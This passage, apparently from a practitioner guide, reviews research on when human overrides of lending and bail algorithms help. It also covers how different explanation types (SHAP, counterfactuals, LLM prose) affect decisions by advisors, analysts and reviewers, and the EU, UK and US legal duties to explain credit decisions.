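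The judges overrode 12% of the recommendations to release and 54% of the recommendations to detain. They usually decided from a written report before speaking to the defendant. The report included facts the tool did not use, such as homelessness or a pretrial officer's warning that the defendant threatened a witness. By law, the judges could consider only the risk of misconduct, meaning a missed court date or a new arrest before the case ended. That makes their decisions easier to evaluate than those of lenders, who may accept more defaults in return for more business.

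The missing outcomes here are those of the defendants whom judges detained. To estimate them, the researchers relied on the court's shift system, which assigned cases to judges almost at random and so gave each judge a comparable mix of defendants. They proceeded in four steps:

1. Take all defendants at or below a given risk score, whom the tool would release if the cut-off stood there.
2. For each judge, calculate the share of these defendants released, and the share of those released who committed misconduct.
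3. Draw a line through the judges' results and extend it to a release rate of 100%. Its value there estimates the misconduct rate if all these defendants had gone free.
4. Repeat this for other cut-offs to find the tool's misconduct rate at each release rate.

The effect of a judge's discretion is then

judge's misconduct rate − tool's misconduct rate at the same release rate.

A positive number means that the judge did worse than the tool. Many judges released nearly everyone with a low score, so the line did not have to extend far. The random assignment was essential, because when the researchers instead assumed the best and then the worst about every detained defendant, the share of judges who did worse than the tool could have been anywhere from 0% to 98%.

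With the full method, Angelova and colleagues found that the judges' discretion raised misconduct by an average of 2.4 percentage points, an increase of 15%. They estimate that 90% of judges did worse than the tool and 10% did better. About 69% did worse than they would have by releasing the same number of defendants at random, though that estimate has a standard error of 14 percentage points.

The misconduct rate was 15.9% among defendants whom judges released, compared with an estimated 14.7% if they had released everyone. By this estimate, the defendants they detained were less risky on average than those they released.

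The result does not depend heavily on the extended line. When the researchers extended it only as far as the most lenient judge and allowed for any outcome beyond that, at least 87% of judges still did worse than the tool. The pattern was similar for missed court dates, new arrests and new violent arrests taken separately.

Better and weaker judges had similar years of experience and overrode the tool about equally often, for similar kinds of defendants. A past career in law enforcement was the only personal characteristic examined that predicted performance, and former police officers were 25 percentage points less likely to be in the better group. Judges who performed better in the first half of their cases also tended to perform better in the second half (the correlation was 0.64 after adjusting for statistical noise), so luck does not explain the differences. But the estimates for individual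 judges were generally too imprecise to show reliably how well each one performed.

The groups differed in how they used information that the tool lacked. Angelova and colleagues predicted each group's decisions from the facts the tool did use, then compared the predictions with the judges' actual decisions. The better judges' actual decisions led to less misconduct than the predicted ones would have, so the other information they used was helping, while the weaker judges' decisions led to more.

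Weaker judges were more likely than better ones to detain defendants with no telephone number or an out-of-state address, neither of which was a strong predictor of risk. They were also more willing to release defendants with aggravating factors, which predicted misconduct. In a survey of 28 of the judges, the better ones reported giving more weight to mental health, substance abuse and financial resources, and less to race.

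The better judges also ordered drug treatment and supervision more often, and money bail less often, so some of their advantage may come from reducing a defendant's risk after release rather than from predicting it.

Weaker judges also overreacted to events that had nothing to do with the case. After an unrelated defendant on release was arrested for a serious violent crime, their release rate fell by 5.6 percentage points over the next four shifts, while the better judges' rate barely changed. The German credit staff who turned down sound customers because of an old default in the same sector may have made a similar mistake.

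### Overrides that a supervisor approved

Overrides may add no information even when a second person approves them. In *Risk Assessment Overrides* (2020), Cohen, Lowenkamp and colleagues examined 259,571 people supervised by US federal probation officers. A tool scored each person on 15 factors and assigned one of four risk levels, which guided how closely officers supervised them. Officers overrode the level for 27,480 people (10.6%), and a supervisory officer had to review and approve every override.

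Missing outcomes are less of a problem here, because an override changed the level of supervision and the researchers could still see whether the person had a new arrest within two years. They measured accuracy with the area under the curve (AUC). This is the probability that a randomly chosen person who had a new arrest had a higher risk level than a randomly chosen person who did not, counting a tie as half. Random guessing scores 0.5, and a perfect ranking scores 1.

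| Kind of override | People | AUC of the original level | AUC after the override |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 27,480 | 0.67 | 0.56 |
| Discretionary | 13,228 | 0.67 | 0.63 |
| Policy on sex offences | 12,321 | 0.66 | 0.51 |
| Other policies | 1,931 | 0.63 | 0.60 |

Most of the damage came from a policy that let officers move people convicted of sex offences to a higher level whatever the tool recommended. Officers put 93% of the people they moved in the highest level. Of those moved, 6.5% of the people the tool had rated low risk had a new arrest, compared with 25% of those it had rated moderate. Because nearly all of them were now in the same level, the level after the override no longer distinguished the two groups. The courts have since changed the policy.

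Closer supervision could have prevented some arrests, making correct overrides look wrong. Cohen and colleagues respond that the overall arrest rate among overridden cases was 15% under both the original and adjusted levels. But both calculations include the same people, so the rates would match whether or not supervision worked. The fall in AUC is therefore weaker evidence of bad judgement than it first appears.

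Over half of the reasons officers gave for discretionary overrides concerned factors that the tool already scored, such as criminal history or employment. Substance abuse alone appeared in a quarter of these overrides. The officers may have thought the tool gave such factors too little weight, but they risked counting them twice.

A supervisor who reads "long history of drug abuse" as the reason for an override may approve it because the fact is true and relevant, without asking whether the score already includes it. The example lender could reduce this risk by showing the model's inputs beside the stated reason on the approval form.

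The study had no comparison group without supervisory approval, so requiring approval may have prevented even worse overrides. Cohen and colleagues do not recommend banning overrides, because officers might then manipulate the scores. They cite developers' suggestions that overrides should not exceed 10% of cases, or perhaps 2–3%, but note that nobody has worked out the best rate. The lender's 6% rate is therefore little help in judging whether its overrides are any good.

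### Randomised tests in lending

A firm can avoid much of the missing-outcome problem by letting a random half of its decision-makers override recommendations and comparing the two halves' whole portfolios. Costello, Down and Mehta (2019), in *Machine + Man*, did this with 428 suppliers that let business customers pay later. A credit-information company gave each supplier a machine-learning model's recommended credit limit for every customer. From the end of November 2018, half of the suppliers could also raise or lower the limit with a slider. They were asked to use it when they had private information about a customer.

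Suppliers with the slider departed further from the recommendations but did not lend more in total. They made many small cuts and fewer large increases. Over the next two months, the share of their customers' debts that became overdue fell by 13% more than in the other group. The improvement came mainly from private companies with no social media accounts. For public companies, and for private ones with accounts, the model did as well without the extra discretion.

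Where several suppliers competed for a customer, discretion made payment worse. Suppliers with the slider also saw a much larger rise in total orders, which suggests that some accepted more risk to win business, though Costello and colleagues could not link the orders to particular customers. Two months is also a short time to judge credit decisions. Some suppliers in the other group could already depart from the recommended limits, so the experiment compares more discretion with less, rather than discretion with none.

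Jansen, Nguyen and Shams (2025), in *Rise of the Machines*, compared human and algorithmic decisions in a randomised experiment on car loans. The algorithm's loans earned 10.2% more profit and had a 6.8% lower default rate. The two performed similarly on simple, low-risk loans, but human performance fell sharply on risky and complex ones. The experiment compared separate human and algorithmic processes, so it does not show whether people could improve the algorithm's decisions by overriding them.

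*Second Opinions* (2026) uses data from LendingClub, an online lender that randomly selects some borrowers for human verification. Among borrowers with identical credit profiles on record, those reviewed by a person received higher interest rates. The increases predicted default better than the model's prediction did alone. The paper attributes this result to reviewers recognising risk that the model had missed, although a higher rate can itself make a loan harder to repay.

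However, better prediction does not always lead to better pricing, because a reviewer can correctly spot a risky borrower and still charge too much. The same paper suggests that reviewers may have raised rates partly out of caution, because they were unsure about the model or worried about their own position.

### Loan officers with the final say

The setting closest to the example lender is a Chinese company that lends to small-business owners. Chen, Cheng and colleagues (2025) describe it in *The Value of Man in AI + Man*. The company relied on loan officers until 2020 and on an AI model alone from 2021. In mid-2023 it brought officers back, because a legal cap on interest rates had led the model to reject too many applicants. The model now recommends whether to approve a loan, along with the amount, interest rate and term. An officer then meets online for about half an hour with the applicant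 and the employee who took the application, and makes the final decision.

For 18,490 loans approved in 2024, the researchers calculated the profit on the officer's terms and subtracted the estimated profit on the model's terms. The difference averaged −0.5% of the amount lent. The median was close to zero, and officers improved on the model's terms in 52% of loans, but a minority of very bad results pulled the average down.

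This comparison only partly tests the officers' overrides. The model had recommended refusing 61% of these loans, but it also produced an amount and a rate for those applicants. Chen and colleagues used those figures to estimate what the company would have earned. For most of the sample, they therefore compared the officer's loan with a loan on different terms, when following the model would have meant making no loan.

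At the example lender, the same method would compare the garage's loan with a smaller, more expensive one that the model never proposed. An override's result on that measure could differ from whether it made or lost money.

The estimates also assume that borrowers would have accepted the model's terms and repaid in the same proportion, even though its average rate was 18.2% and the officers' was 14.5%. This assumption may overstate the model's performance. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that some of its rates may have been impractical, but their main findings held when they substituted the company's average rate. They also had no outcomes for applicants whom officers refused, so the missing-outcome problem remains. Their evidence is more useful for comparing good and bad conditions for human judgement than for estimating how much that judgement is worth.

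### What people know that the model does not

In the studies where human judgement helped, people usually had relevant information that the model lacked. In Costello's study, suppliers improved on the model only for customers with little public information. In China, loan officers' results were better by about 0.9% of the amount lent when their notes recorded that the borrower's family would help. One officer, for example, noted that a client's son was willing to share the interest payments. Notes explaining lawsuits also helped, because a borrower with a pending case might be the one suing.

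By contrast, the German savings bankers studied by Yang and colleagues had no extra information and did not measurably improve on the AI's advice. The probation officers often cited facts the tool had already scored. A person who only reweighs the model's own inputs is unlikely to improve on its advice, because weighing those inputs is what the model does best.

To override well, people need extra information and must also know which cases to change. The weaker bail judges had the same reports as the better ones. *The Power of Disagreement* (Wang, Zhang and Lu, 2025) tested this in a field experiment with loan evaluators who worked with an already accurate algorithm. Only some evaluators could see the main factors behind its recommendations.

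Lu explains in ASU News' *Keeping tabs on the algorithm* that seeing these factors made evaluators' overrides more selective and more effective, without making them disagree much more often. They did best when they overrode the algorithm because its stated reasons contradicted each other or did not fit the applicant. At the example lender, that might be a refusal for "high existing debt" when the accounts show that the café has repaid its loans. Evaluators wrongly refused fewer qualified applicants without approving significantly more risky ones, but disagreeing too often made decisions worse.

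Lu and Zhang report in *1 + 1 > 2?* that evaluators at a large Asian microloan company made better decisions when they had both a large amount of information and the machine's explanations.

### Two kinds of difficult case

Costello's suppliers did best with obscure customers, while the human underwriters in the car-loan experiment did worst with risky and complex loans. The results are compatible if the cases were difficult for different reasons. A model has little data on an obscure customer, and a supplier who takes weekly orders from that customer can provide the missing information. A complex loan may come with plenty of data that a person struggles to combine.

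The Chinese results support this distinction. Relative to the model, officers did about 1.4 percentage points worse when the borrower also had loans from other institutions, and 0.7 points worse in industries where the officers had little experience. Both kinds of case require combining many facts, and the model had more than 20,000 variables to draw on.

Fatigue seems to matter less. Officers' results were 0.2 to 0.4 points worse in the busiest hours and in the half-hour before dinner. Neither effect was statistically detectable when Chen and colleagues analysed all the factors together, but the two periods overlap, so their effects are hard to separate. A lender deciding where to restrict overrides would do better to consider the borrower's debts than the time of day.

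The example lender could therefore expect overrides to improve decisions more for a two-year-old joinery firm with one big contract than for an established wholesaler with six bank loans. For the wholesaler, checking that the model has the right figures would be safer than letting an analyst reweigh them.

### Incentives and personal ties

People also override for reasons unrelated to accuracy. In China, loan officers' results were about one percentage point worse when they came from the same hometown as the borrower. Results were also worse when an officer set a rate at or below the one suggested by the employee who brought in the application, which may indicate that the two had a personal connection. The company displayed everyone's progress on a large screen, and officers who had approved fewer loans than their colleagues did 0.7 percentage points worse.

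In July 2024, the company began giving equal weight to how many loans officers approved and how many of their recent loans defaulted when it judged their performance. Afterwards, Chen and colleagues could no longer detect the effect of hometown ties, and family support and explained lawsuits were associated with larger gains than before. Pressure from colleagues' progress still hurt results, and the losses on complex cases grew. They compared the two halves of one year without a control group, so other changes may have contributed. Still, a lender that pays its advisors by volume should be cautious about blaming their poor overrides on poor judgement.

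Fear of blame can have the opposite effect. Nearly all the probation officers' overrides raised the risk level, and Cohen and colleagues report that many officers preferred to err on the side of caution with people convicted of sex offences. The officers may have feared being blamed if someone they left at a low level reoffended. Albright suggested the same of the bail judges in Kentucky.

### Whether the person or the model decides last

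In most of these studies the person makes the final decision, so it reflects their friendships and targets as well as their knowledge. The alternative is to let the person supply information and the model decide. Chen and colleagues describe research by Cao and others (2024) in which a model used human stock analysts' forecasts as one of its inputs. The forecasts helped most for companies that were hard to value from their accounts, such as those with many intangible assets.

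Angelova and colleagues similarly suggest giving the algorithm the information that the best judges use. The example lender could add a field for signed contracts to its application form. After enough loans, the model could estimate how much a contract reduces the risk of default and apply the same weight to every applicant, whichever advisor they saw.

This works only for information that recurs and that people can record consistently. The model cannot learn the effect of floods from data that includes none, and a vague field such as "good character" would allow an advisor's bias to affect the recommendation again. Advisors would also have a reason to report contracts selectively, so an operations clerk would have to check them. The lender still needs a person who can make the final decision in rare circumstances.

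### Edits to a language model's drafts

All these studies concern systems that produce a score, a yes-or-no recommendation or the terms of a loan. The Chinese company's model uses language models to analyse some of its material, but the company's officers respond to a recommended decision, amount, rate and term. None of the experiments measured whether people improve a language-model assistant's answers by editing them. An advisor's skill at spotting a wrong sentence may be only weakly related to her skill at judging a borrower.

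A test of edits has an advantage over a test of loan decisions because the rejected version still exists. The lender can save each draft with the letter its advisor sent, and ask a reader who does not know which is which to count the serious errors in both.

Suppose 20 of 200 draft letters contain one serious error each. Advisors correct 12 of them, miss 8, and introduce a serious error into 5 letters that were sound. The number of letters with a serious error falls from 20 to 13, so the editing helps, but the net reduction is 7 rather than 12.

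The lender still can't see how a client would have responded to the unsent draft. Similarly, if an analyst stops an agent from changing a repayment date, the lender can test the change in a copy of the system to see whether it would have caused an error, but the test won't show whether the client would have complained.

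## Choosing how much explanation each role receives

Evaluators at a microloan company overrode an algorithm more selectively once they could see the main factors behind its advice. But in several recent experiments, explanations led people to accept more wrong advice, and in one, people whose pay depended on repayment often chose not to see the reasons. A lender therefore has to choose what kind of explanation to give each user, and how much.

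### Kinds of explanation

A local explanation accounts for one recommendation, while a global explanation describes how the model behaves in general. Pérez-Cruz, Prenio and colleagues (2025) use these terms in *Managing explanations*, a paper from the Financial Stability Institute, which supports financial regulators around the world. A customer who has been refused mostly needs a local explanation, and the people who build, test or regulate a model need global ones. The first four kinds in this table are local and the last two are global.

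| Kind of explanation | Example at the lender | What it cannot show |
|---|---|---|
| Reasons for one case | "High existing debt" | How much the reason mattered, or whether the debt figure is right |
| Feature contributions | Debts added five percentage points to the estimate | What the estimate would be with lower debts |
| What would have changed the result | With debts of 35,000, the model would have recommended approval | Whether lower debts would make this client safer |
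| Confidence | The risk is probably between 11% and 22% | Whether the model has missed something about this client |
| Overall behaviour | Estimates climb steeply when debts are high and turnover is falling | Why one client got a refusal |
| Documentation of data and testing | The model learned from ten years of loans, few of them to florists | Whether the model still works today |

Suppose a florist who is a sole trader applies to the example lender. Her debts of 60,000 equal half a year's turnover, and her turnover fell by a quarter last year. The model estimates her risk of default at 16% and recommends refusal. Feature contributions show how much each fact the model used raised or lowered that estimate relative to the average applicant's.

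| | Percentage points |
|---|---|
| Average applicant | 7 |
| Debts equal to half a year's turnover | +5 |
| Turnover down by a quarter | +4 |
| Only three years in business | +2 |
| No missed payments | −2 |
| Estimate for the florist | 16 |

UK financial firms often calculate contributions with a method called SHAP, which deals with factors that affect each other. In this model, high debts alone would add 2 points and falling turnover alone would add 1. Together they add 9, because a firm with shrinking sales struggles to repay large debts. SHAP therefore considers the factors in both orders. Debts add 2 points if they come first and 8 (9 − 1) if they come after the fall in turnover, so their contribution is

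(2 + 8) / 2 = 5.

The same calculation for turnover gives (1 + 7) / 2 = 4. With more factors, the method averages over every possible order.

The contributions add up correctly, but they are a poor guide to what the florist should change. Subtracting the 5 points for debts suggests that her estimate would be 11% with average debts, still too high for a loan. It would actually be 8%, because falling turnover adds only 1 point when debts are average.

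A counterfactual explanation answers the florist's question by identifying a change that would have reversed the result. Her estimate would have been 9% with either debts of 35,000 or steady turnover, so the lender has to decide which change to mention. A counterfactual also describes the model rather than the business. If the florist repaid the bank with an unrecorded loan from her brother, her estimate would fall even though she would still owe as much.

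Confidence in an estimate is easy to confuse with the risk being estimated. The 16% is the florist's estimated chance of default, and it doesn't measure how much evidence supports that estimate. If the model was trained on few florists, the range around the estimate may be wide enough to include the 10% cut-off, which is a good reason for an analyst to look at the file. The lender should first check the model's estimates against the outcomes of past loans. About 16% of the loans with estimates near 16% should have defaulted.

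Pérez-Cruz and colleagues warn that methods for explaining complex models can give wrong explanations. SHAP and similar tools analyse a model from outside after it has produced a result, so their explanation may not match how the model reached it. Small changes in the data can also produce very different explanations, so two florists with nearly identical accounts might get different main reasons for refusal. There is no agreed test of whether an explanation is correct or complete.

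The lender could avoid much of this by using a simple model, such as a short decision tree whose branches anyone can follow. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues suggest that regulators could ask developers to justify choosing a complex model over a simpler one. A small gain in accuracy might not be worth the loss of a reliable explanation.

### Reasons written by a language model

A language-model assistant can explain its answers in fluent prose, but Pérez-Cruz and colleagues note that such explanations can resemble human reasoning without reflecting how the model reached its conclusion. The reasoning that newer models write out before answering has the same weakness.

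A model risk reviewer can test a reason the assistant gives by changing the fact it refers to. Suppose the assistant recommends a three-year loan over a five-year one and gives the florist's seasonal income as the reason. The reviewer removes the seasonal pattern from a copy of the file and asks again. The answers can vary even when the file hasn't changed, so she asks 20 times with each version. If the assistant recommends three years just as often without the pattern, the stated reason probably made little difference.

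Advisors can't run that test for every letter, but if the assistant links each statement to a passage in the product guide, they can check whether the passage supports the statement. They can do this without knowing how the model produced the statement.

### Spotting mistakes in credit decisions

The largest of the recent experiments, run for the UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), tested whether people could spot mistakes in credit decisions. *Credit where credit is due* (Belton, Bogiatzis-Gibbons and colleagues, 2025) asked 8,860 UK adults to imagine they had applied for a credit card. Each person judged five decisions that a lender had made with an algorithm's help, and earned money for correct answers.

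One approval and one refusal were right, and three other refusals were wrong:

- The algorithm used a debt collection record that the applicant did not have.
- It relied only on the applicant's past debt collections, despite an income of £180,000 and light use of credit.
- It took no account of an income of £280,000.

The researchers randomly gave each participant one of four explanations. The first listed all the data available to the algorithm, with the source of each item and the average for past applicants, but did not show how the algorithm used the data. The second listed only the factors the algorithm had used, with the importance and effect of each. The third added averages and sources to that list, and the fourth also gave the exact decision rule.

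| | All available data | Factors used | Factors, averages and sources | The same, plus the rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Challenged the wrong record | 92% | +2 points | +2 points | No change |
| Challenged the reliance on one factor | 77% | −6 points | −6 points | −18 points |
| Challenged the neglect of income | 51% | −11 points | −15 points | −20 points |
| Felt confident about challenging wrong decisions | 72% | +6 points | +4 points | +4 points |

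Explaining how the algorithm worked helped people slightly when they could compare a figure with the applicant's profile, but hurt when they had to judge whether the algorithm's logic made sense. Belton and colleagues suggest that people who saw the logic checked whether the algorithm had followed it, instead of asking whether it was sound. Adding the rule to an otherwise identical explanation made people worse at detecting all three mistakes, which supports this interpretation.

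The people who saw only the data were the least confident but judged best overall, answering 82% correctly. Someone who accepted the approval and challenged every refusal would have done almost as well, scoring 80%. However, this group did not simply challenge every refusal, since 94% of them accepted the correct one.

The participants were members of the public judging invented cases. Every group received an explanation, so the experiment compares kinds of explanation but cannot show whether any of them is better than none. A trained analyst might be less willing to accept a bad rule. But an analyst who sees only the factors the model used has the same difficulty as the participants, because those factors don't include facts the model ignored.

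### Persuasive prose and wrong advice

Giving written reasons for an AI's recommendations can make people more likely to follow them without improving their decisions. In *Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations* (Lane, Boussioux and colleagues, 2025), 228 evaluators screened 48 proposals. Some worked alone, some saw an AI's recommendations, and others saw the recommendations with written reasons. Across 3,002 decisions, evaluators with AI were 19% more likely to agree with its recommendations than those working alone, especially when it advised rejection. Written reasons increased agreement further, but the decisions were no better than with recommendations alone.

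*AI explanations may do more harm than good* (Wright, 2026) reports later findings from the same research. Recommendations improved decisions only when they came without reasons. Adding reasons led evaluators to reject more proposals that an independent expert panel would have advanced. The researchers concluded that evaluators had accepted persuasive text instead of checking for themselves.

A lender would struggle to notice this effect, because wrongful refusals leave no defaults behind.

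In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026) found a similar pattern in a laboratory task. They asked 320 people to predict either whether someone earned above a certain income or whether a student would pass a course. Everyone saw a prediction from GPT-4o, an older language model. Some saw only the prediction, while others also saw an explanation in a neutral, persuasive or extremely persuasive style.

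The explanations did not measurably change accuracy. People followed the AI more often when they had a neutral explanation than when they had only the prediction. In an exploratory analysis, much of this increase came from cases where the AI was wrong. The extremely persuasive explanations did not raise reliance further, but they slowed people down. In the two persuasive groups, 23% of people were more accurate than the AI, compared with 31% in the other two groups, but this difference could be due to chance.

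A 2022 review by Schemmer and others, cited by Marusich and colleagues, had already found that explanations often did not improve decisions more than the AI's prediction alone did. The reviewed explanations were mostly lists of factors or rules, so the 2025 and 2026 experiments extend the concern to fluent prose.

The effect also depends on what an explanation contains. In the pilot for *An Empirical Evaluation of Predicted Outcomes as Explanations in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2022), people accepted 62% of wrong recommendations with no explanation, 63% when they saw the factors behind the recommendations, and 71% when they saw the predicted outcomes instead. The pilot was small and its participants varied widely, but the result is a reason not to put "refusing saves 3,000 on average" beside the florist's estimate. That figure comes from the same 16%, so it adds no evidence, but it could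 make the recommendation look better supported.

### Avoiding and undervaluing explanations

Providing an explanation doesn't ensure that a user will read it. In *Preference for Explainable AI*, Chan (2026) had participants act as loan officers who used an AI's predictions to decide on real loans of $10,000. When an explanation showed that the AI had penalised borrowers for being female or non-White, participants were more likely to override the recommendation that would have made the most profit. But when their bonus depended on repayment, they tended to look at the prediction and avoid the explanation.

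*Explanations on Mute*, the Harvard Business School AI Institute's summary of an earlier version of the study, reports that about 80% of participants chose to see the risk scores, but only about 45% chose to see explanations when they had the option. In a condition that drew attention to fairness checks, people with the repayment bonus were about 10 percentage points more likely to skip the explanation than people with neutral pay. This gap nearly disappeared when the explanations contained no information about race or gender, so participants were not simply avoiding extra reading. Chan interprets their behavior as a preference not to know.

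A second experiment found a different reason for neglecting explanations. The AI had rated a loan as high risk, possibly because the borrower had been out of work for two years. Participants said how much they would pay to learn whether that gap was the cause, then learned that the borrower had spent the two years earning a professional certificate. This should have made the explanation more valuable, because if the gap was the cause, the rating was probably too high. Instead, the amount they would pay fell by 26%. It rose, by 24%, only when the researchers took participants through the logic.

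An advisor at the example lender could easily make the same mistake. If she knows that a garage closed for its owner's operation, she may think she already understands the case. But the closure matters to the estimate only if the fall in turnover raised it. If the garage was refused because of its debts, the operation is irrelevant.

To respond to both problems, the lender should show the main reasons on the same screen as the recommendation, so that nobody can see one without the other. It should also ask the advisor whether she knows anything that changes one of those reasons. The lender needs model risk reviewers to check separately for possible discrimination, since staff whose pay depends on the loans may prefer not to look for it.

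### Where explanations have helped

Explanations have helped most when people could compare them with something they already knew or could check. The microloan evaluators improved this way, and ASU News adds that loan officers decided more accurately and fairly when the researchers encouraged them to evaluate the AI's recommendations critically. In the FCA experiment, a shorter list of factors helped people spot a record that contradicted the applicant's profile. In Chan's second experiment, explanations improved accuracy when they complemented what participants already knew.

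Telling users how uncertain a prediction is can also help. Marusich and colleagues cite their own 2024 study, in which people made better decisions when they saw a prediction with its uncertainty than when they saw the prediction alone. Seeing the uncertainty gives users a reason to look harder at some cases, which they may lack if persuasive written explanations make every case look equally well supported.

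These results are compatible with the failures. An advisor can check "Turnover fell by a quarter" against the accounts and what she knows about the shop, but "The applicant's trading position raises significant concerns about resilience" gives her nothing to check. Explanations for staff should therefore give facts and figures, with their sources, and leave out general argument.

### What the law requires firms to explain

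Several laws set a minimum for what clients must be told, however much the lender explains to its staff. Under Article 15(1)(h) of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), people can ask for meaningful information about the logic of an automated decision. The EU's Court of Justice (CJEU) interpreted that right in February 2025, in a case where a mobile phone operator in Austria had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract after an automated check by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet. Her credit score was good, according to *Credit reference agencies, consumer profiling and the GDPR* (2025).

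According to the Court's press release on the ruling, CJEU's *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the firm must describe the procedure and principles it "actually applied", so that the person can understand which of their data it used and how. Handing over the algorithm is not enough. It may be appropriate to explain how far different data would have changed the result. A firm that considers some of the information a trade secret must give it to the regulator or a court, which then decides how much the person may see.

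An explanation that only approximates a complex model may not describe the procedure "actually applied". If SHAP gives debts as the main reason for the lender's decision about the florist, but the model relied mostly on turnover, the lender has described a procedure it did not use.

The Court's suggestion about different data amounts to a counterfactual explanation. *Understanding Consumer Preferences for Explanations Generated by XAI Algorithms* (2021), which covered loan applications and online advertising, found that users did not like counterfactuals much. Their dislike is a weak reason to leave counterfactuals out, because the FCA participants felt best informed by the explanations that served them worst.

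The duty may still apply when a person signs off on the decision. In its 2023 SCHUFA judgment, the Court held that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender draws strongly on the score. The GDPR protects individuals, so it would cover the florist as a sole trader but would not cover a company.

In the UK, the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 of the UK GDPR with Articles 22A to 22D. *FCA AI strategy*, a developers' guide to lending rules, describes the new articles as more permissive. Firms may make more decisions automatically, but people can still get information about a significant automated decision, contest it and ask for human intervention. The ICO, the UK data protection regulator, confirms in *What goes into an explanation?* that all the Act's data-protection provisions are now in force.

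The same guidance describes six types of explanation: the reasons for a decision, who is responsible, what data the system used, fairness, safety and performance, and impact. Each can cover the result of one case or the process behind the system. A firm doesn't have to give everyone all six. The florist might want the reasons, the data and the name of someone who can review the decision, while an auditor would want evidence of fairness and performance. ICO also advises firms to explain how an AI recommendation informed a human decision.

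The FCA has no rules specifically about explaining AI, but Belton and colleagues point out that its Consumer Duty requires firms to give retail customers the information they need to make effective and properly informed decisions. Where appropriate, firms must also test whether their communications work.

*Article 86* of the EU AI Act lets people ask for an explanation when an organisation uses a high-risk AI system to make a decision about them that significantly affects them in a harmful way. The explanation covers the system's role and the main elements of the decision. This right applies only where other EU law does not already provide it.

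It is unclear whether anyone can use this right yet. Article 86 was due to apply from 2 August 2026. *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026), a summary by the law firm Cuatrecasas, reports that the amendment postponing Article 14 covers sections 1 to 3 of the Act's third chapter. Article 86 is outside those sections, but the rules that define a high-risk system are inside them. A consumer lender would be prudent to prepare its explanations now.

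In the United States, Regulation B, under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, requires a lender that refuses credit to give the applicant the specific main reasons or notice of the right to ask for them. Saying that the applicant's score was too low is not enough. The rule also covers loans to businesses, although larger businesses have to request the reasons. A lender with US clients would therefore owe reasons to a bakery that is a company as well as to the florist.

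None of these duties settles what a clerk or a supervisor should see. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues note that most existing requirements for models do not distinguish between audiences, and suggest that regulators may need to tailor them to each audience. They also propose allowing some complex models that fall slightly short on explanation if they perform much better than simpler ones. Firms would have to test and monitor these models more and be ready to stop using them quickly. These are proposals for regulators and do not bind any lender.

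### One refusal in five versions

*Why does explainable AI miss the mark?*, a blog post about a paper by Ziyang Guo, Berk Ustun and a co-author, argues that people should design and evaluate explanations for a specific purpose. At the example lender, each role's task on the florist's file determines that purpose.

The advisor has to tell the florist. The credit card messages in FCA's *Annex. Credit where credit is due* (2025) offer a useful model, because they set each applicant's figures beside the average for past applicants, gave the source, and invited a challenge. The lender's letter could read:

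"We have decided not to offer you this loan. The main reasons are that your debts equal half a year's turnover and that your turnover fell by a quarter last year. The average applicant's debts equal a quarter of a year's turnover. Our figure for your debts, 60,000, comes from a credit agency's report dated five months ago. If your debts had been 35,000 and nothing else had changed, our system would have recommended the loan. If any figure is wrong or out of date, or you think we have missed something important, you can contact your advisor, and an analyst will then review the decision."

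The florist replies that she has since repaid a van loan of 25,000. Her debts are now 35,000, so the estimate falls to 9% and the model recommends the loan. She could correct the mistake because the letter gave the figure and its date. If the letter had mentioned only "high existing debt", she might have assumed that the lender knew about the repayment.

| Role | Task | What the person sees about the florist |
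|---|---|---|
| Advisor | Tell the client and notice missing facts | "Refuse, 16%. Main reasons: high debts, falling turnover." The letter; the source and date of each figure; a list of things the model does not consider, such as signed contracts |
| Analyst | Check the case | The full accounts first. Then the contributions: 7 + 5 + 4 + 2 − 2 = 16; the estimate with debts of 35,000, which is 9%; ten similar firms and how they repaid |
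| Operations staff | Route the exception | "Client disputes the debt figure. Get a new credit report. If debts are not 60,000, correct the figure and rerun the model. If they are, return the file to the advisor." |
| Model risk reviewer | Test the model | Everything the analyst sees, without the client's name, plus the model's documentation and test results: "Of 500 past loans with estimates between 14% and 18%, 80 defaulted (16%)." |
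| Supervisor | Judge the team | "Refused for high debts; staff followed the model. Of this team's 100 refusals this month, 30 used credit reports more than three months old. The other team had 5." |

The advisor doesn't need the contributions. If she saw them, she would have to explain why 5 points for debts doesn't mean that average debts would give 11%, which a client could reasonably find baffling. She needs the list of things the model does not consider, because it prompts her to mention the kind of fact that justifies an override. The counterfactual could tempt her to alter the debt figure, but she can't because the lender locks the figures.

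The analyst sees the accounts before the contributions, as she does when reviewing an override. The FCA results suggest that if she saw the contributions first, she would probably check only whether the recommendation followed from the model's logic. She can also compare the case with similar past ones. *One Explanation Does Not Fit All* (2019), a guide to a set of explanation tools, recommends such cases for loan officers, who can see how customers with similar profiles repaid. The ten firms should include some that defaulted and some that repaid, since a list chosen to match the recommendation would only make the recommendation more persuasive.

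The clerk gets an instruction instead of an explanation of the model. Knowing that debts added 5 points would not help the clerk obtain a credit report and might encourage them to treat small discrepancies as unimportant.

The reviewer receives the most explanation because she has to decide whether the explanations are true as well as whether the estimates are accurate. She might change the florist's turnover by 1% and see whether the main reason given for the estimate changes. If it does, the lender should not put that reason in a letter. She also compares how much each factor contributed to the estimates across many applicants, to see whether the model penalises a group, directly or through something closely linked to it, such as a postcode.

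The supervisor needs less detail about the florist and more about the team, because some problems are visible only across many cases. One old credit report is a minor lapse, but 30 in a month suggest that the team has stopped ordering new ones.

### Testing an explanation before using it

The lender should test each version on its intended users, using past loans with known outcomes. Suppose the model would have recommended approving 1,000 such loans, of which 950 were repaid and 50 defaulted. Analysts review half of them with a written rationale and half without, and the lender scales each half's results up to the full 1,000.

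| | Without the rationale | With the rationale |
|---|---|---|
| Good loans approved | 912 of 950 | 931 of 950 |
| Bad loans approved | 40 of 50 | 45 of 50 |
| Correct decisions | 922 | 936 |

Counting correct decisions would have misled the lender, because the rationale increases them by 14 but loses money. The 19 extra good loans earn 95,000, while the 5 extra bad ones lose 225,000.

Asking the analysts which version they prefer could mislead the lender too. In the FCA experiment, 62% of people who saw only the data thought they had enough information. That share was 16 percentage points higher among people who also saw the decision rule, even though they made the most mistakes.

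## Deciding what must be escalated, to whom and how fast

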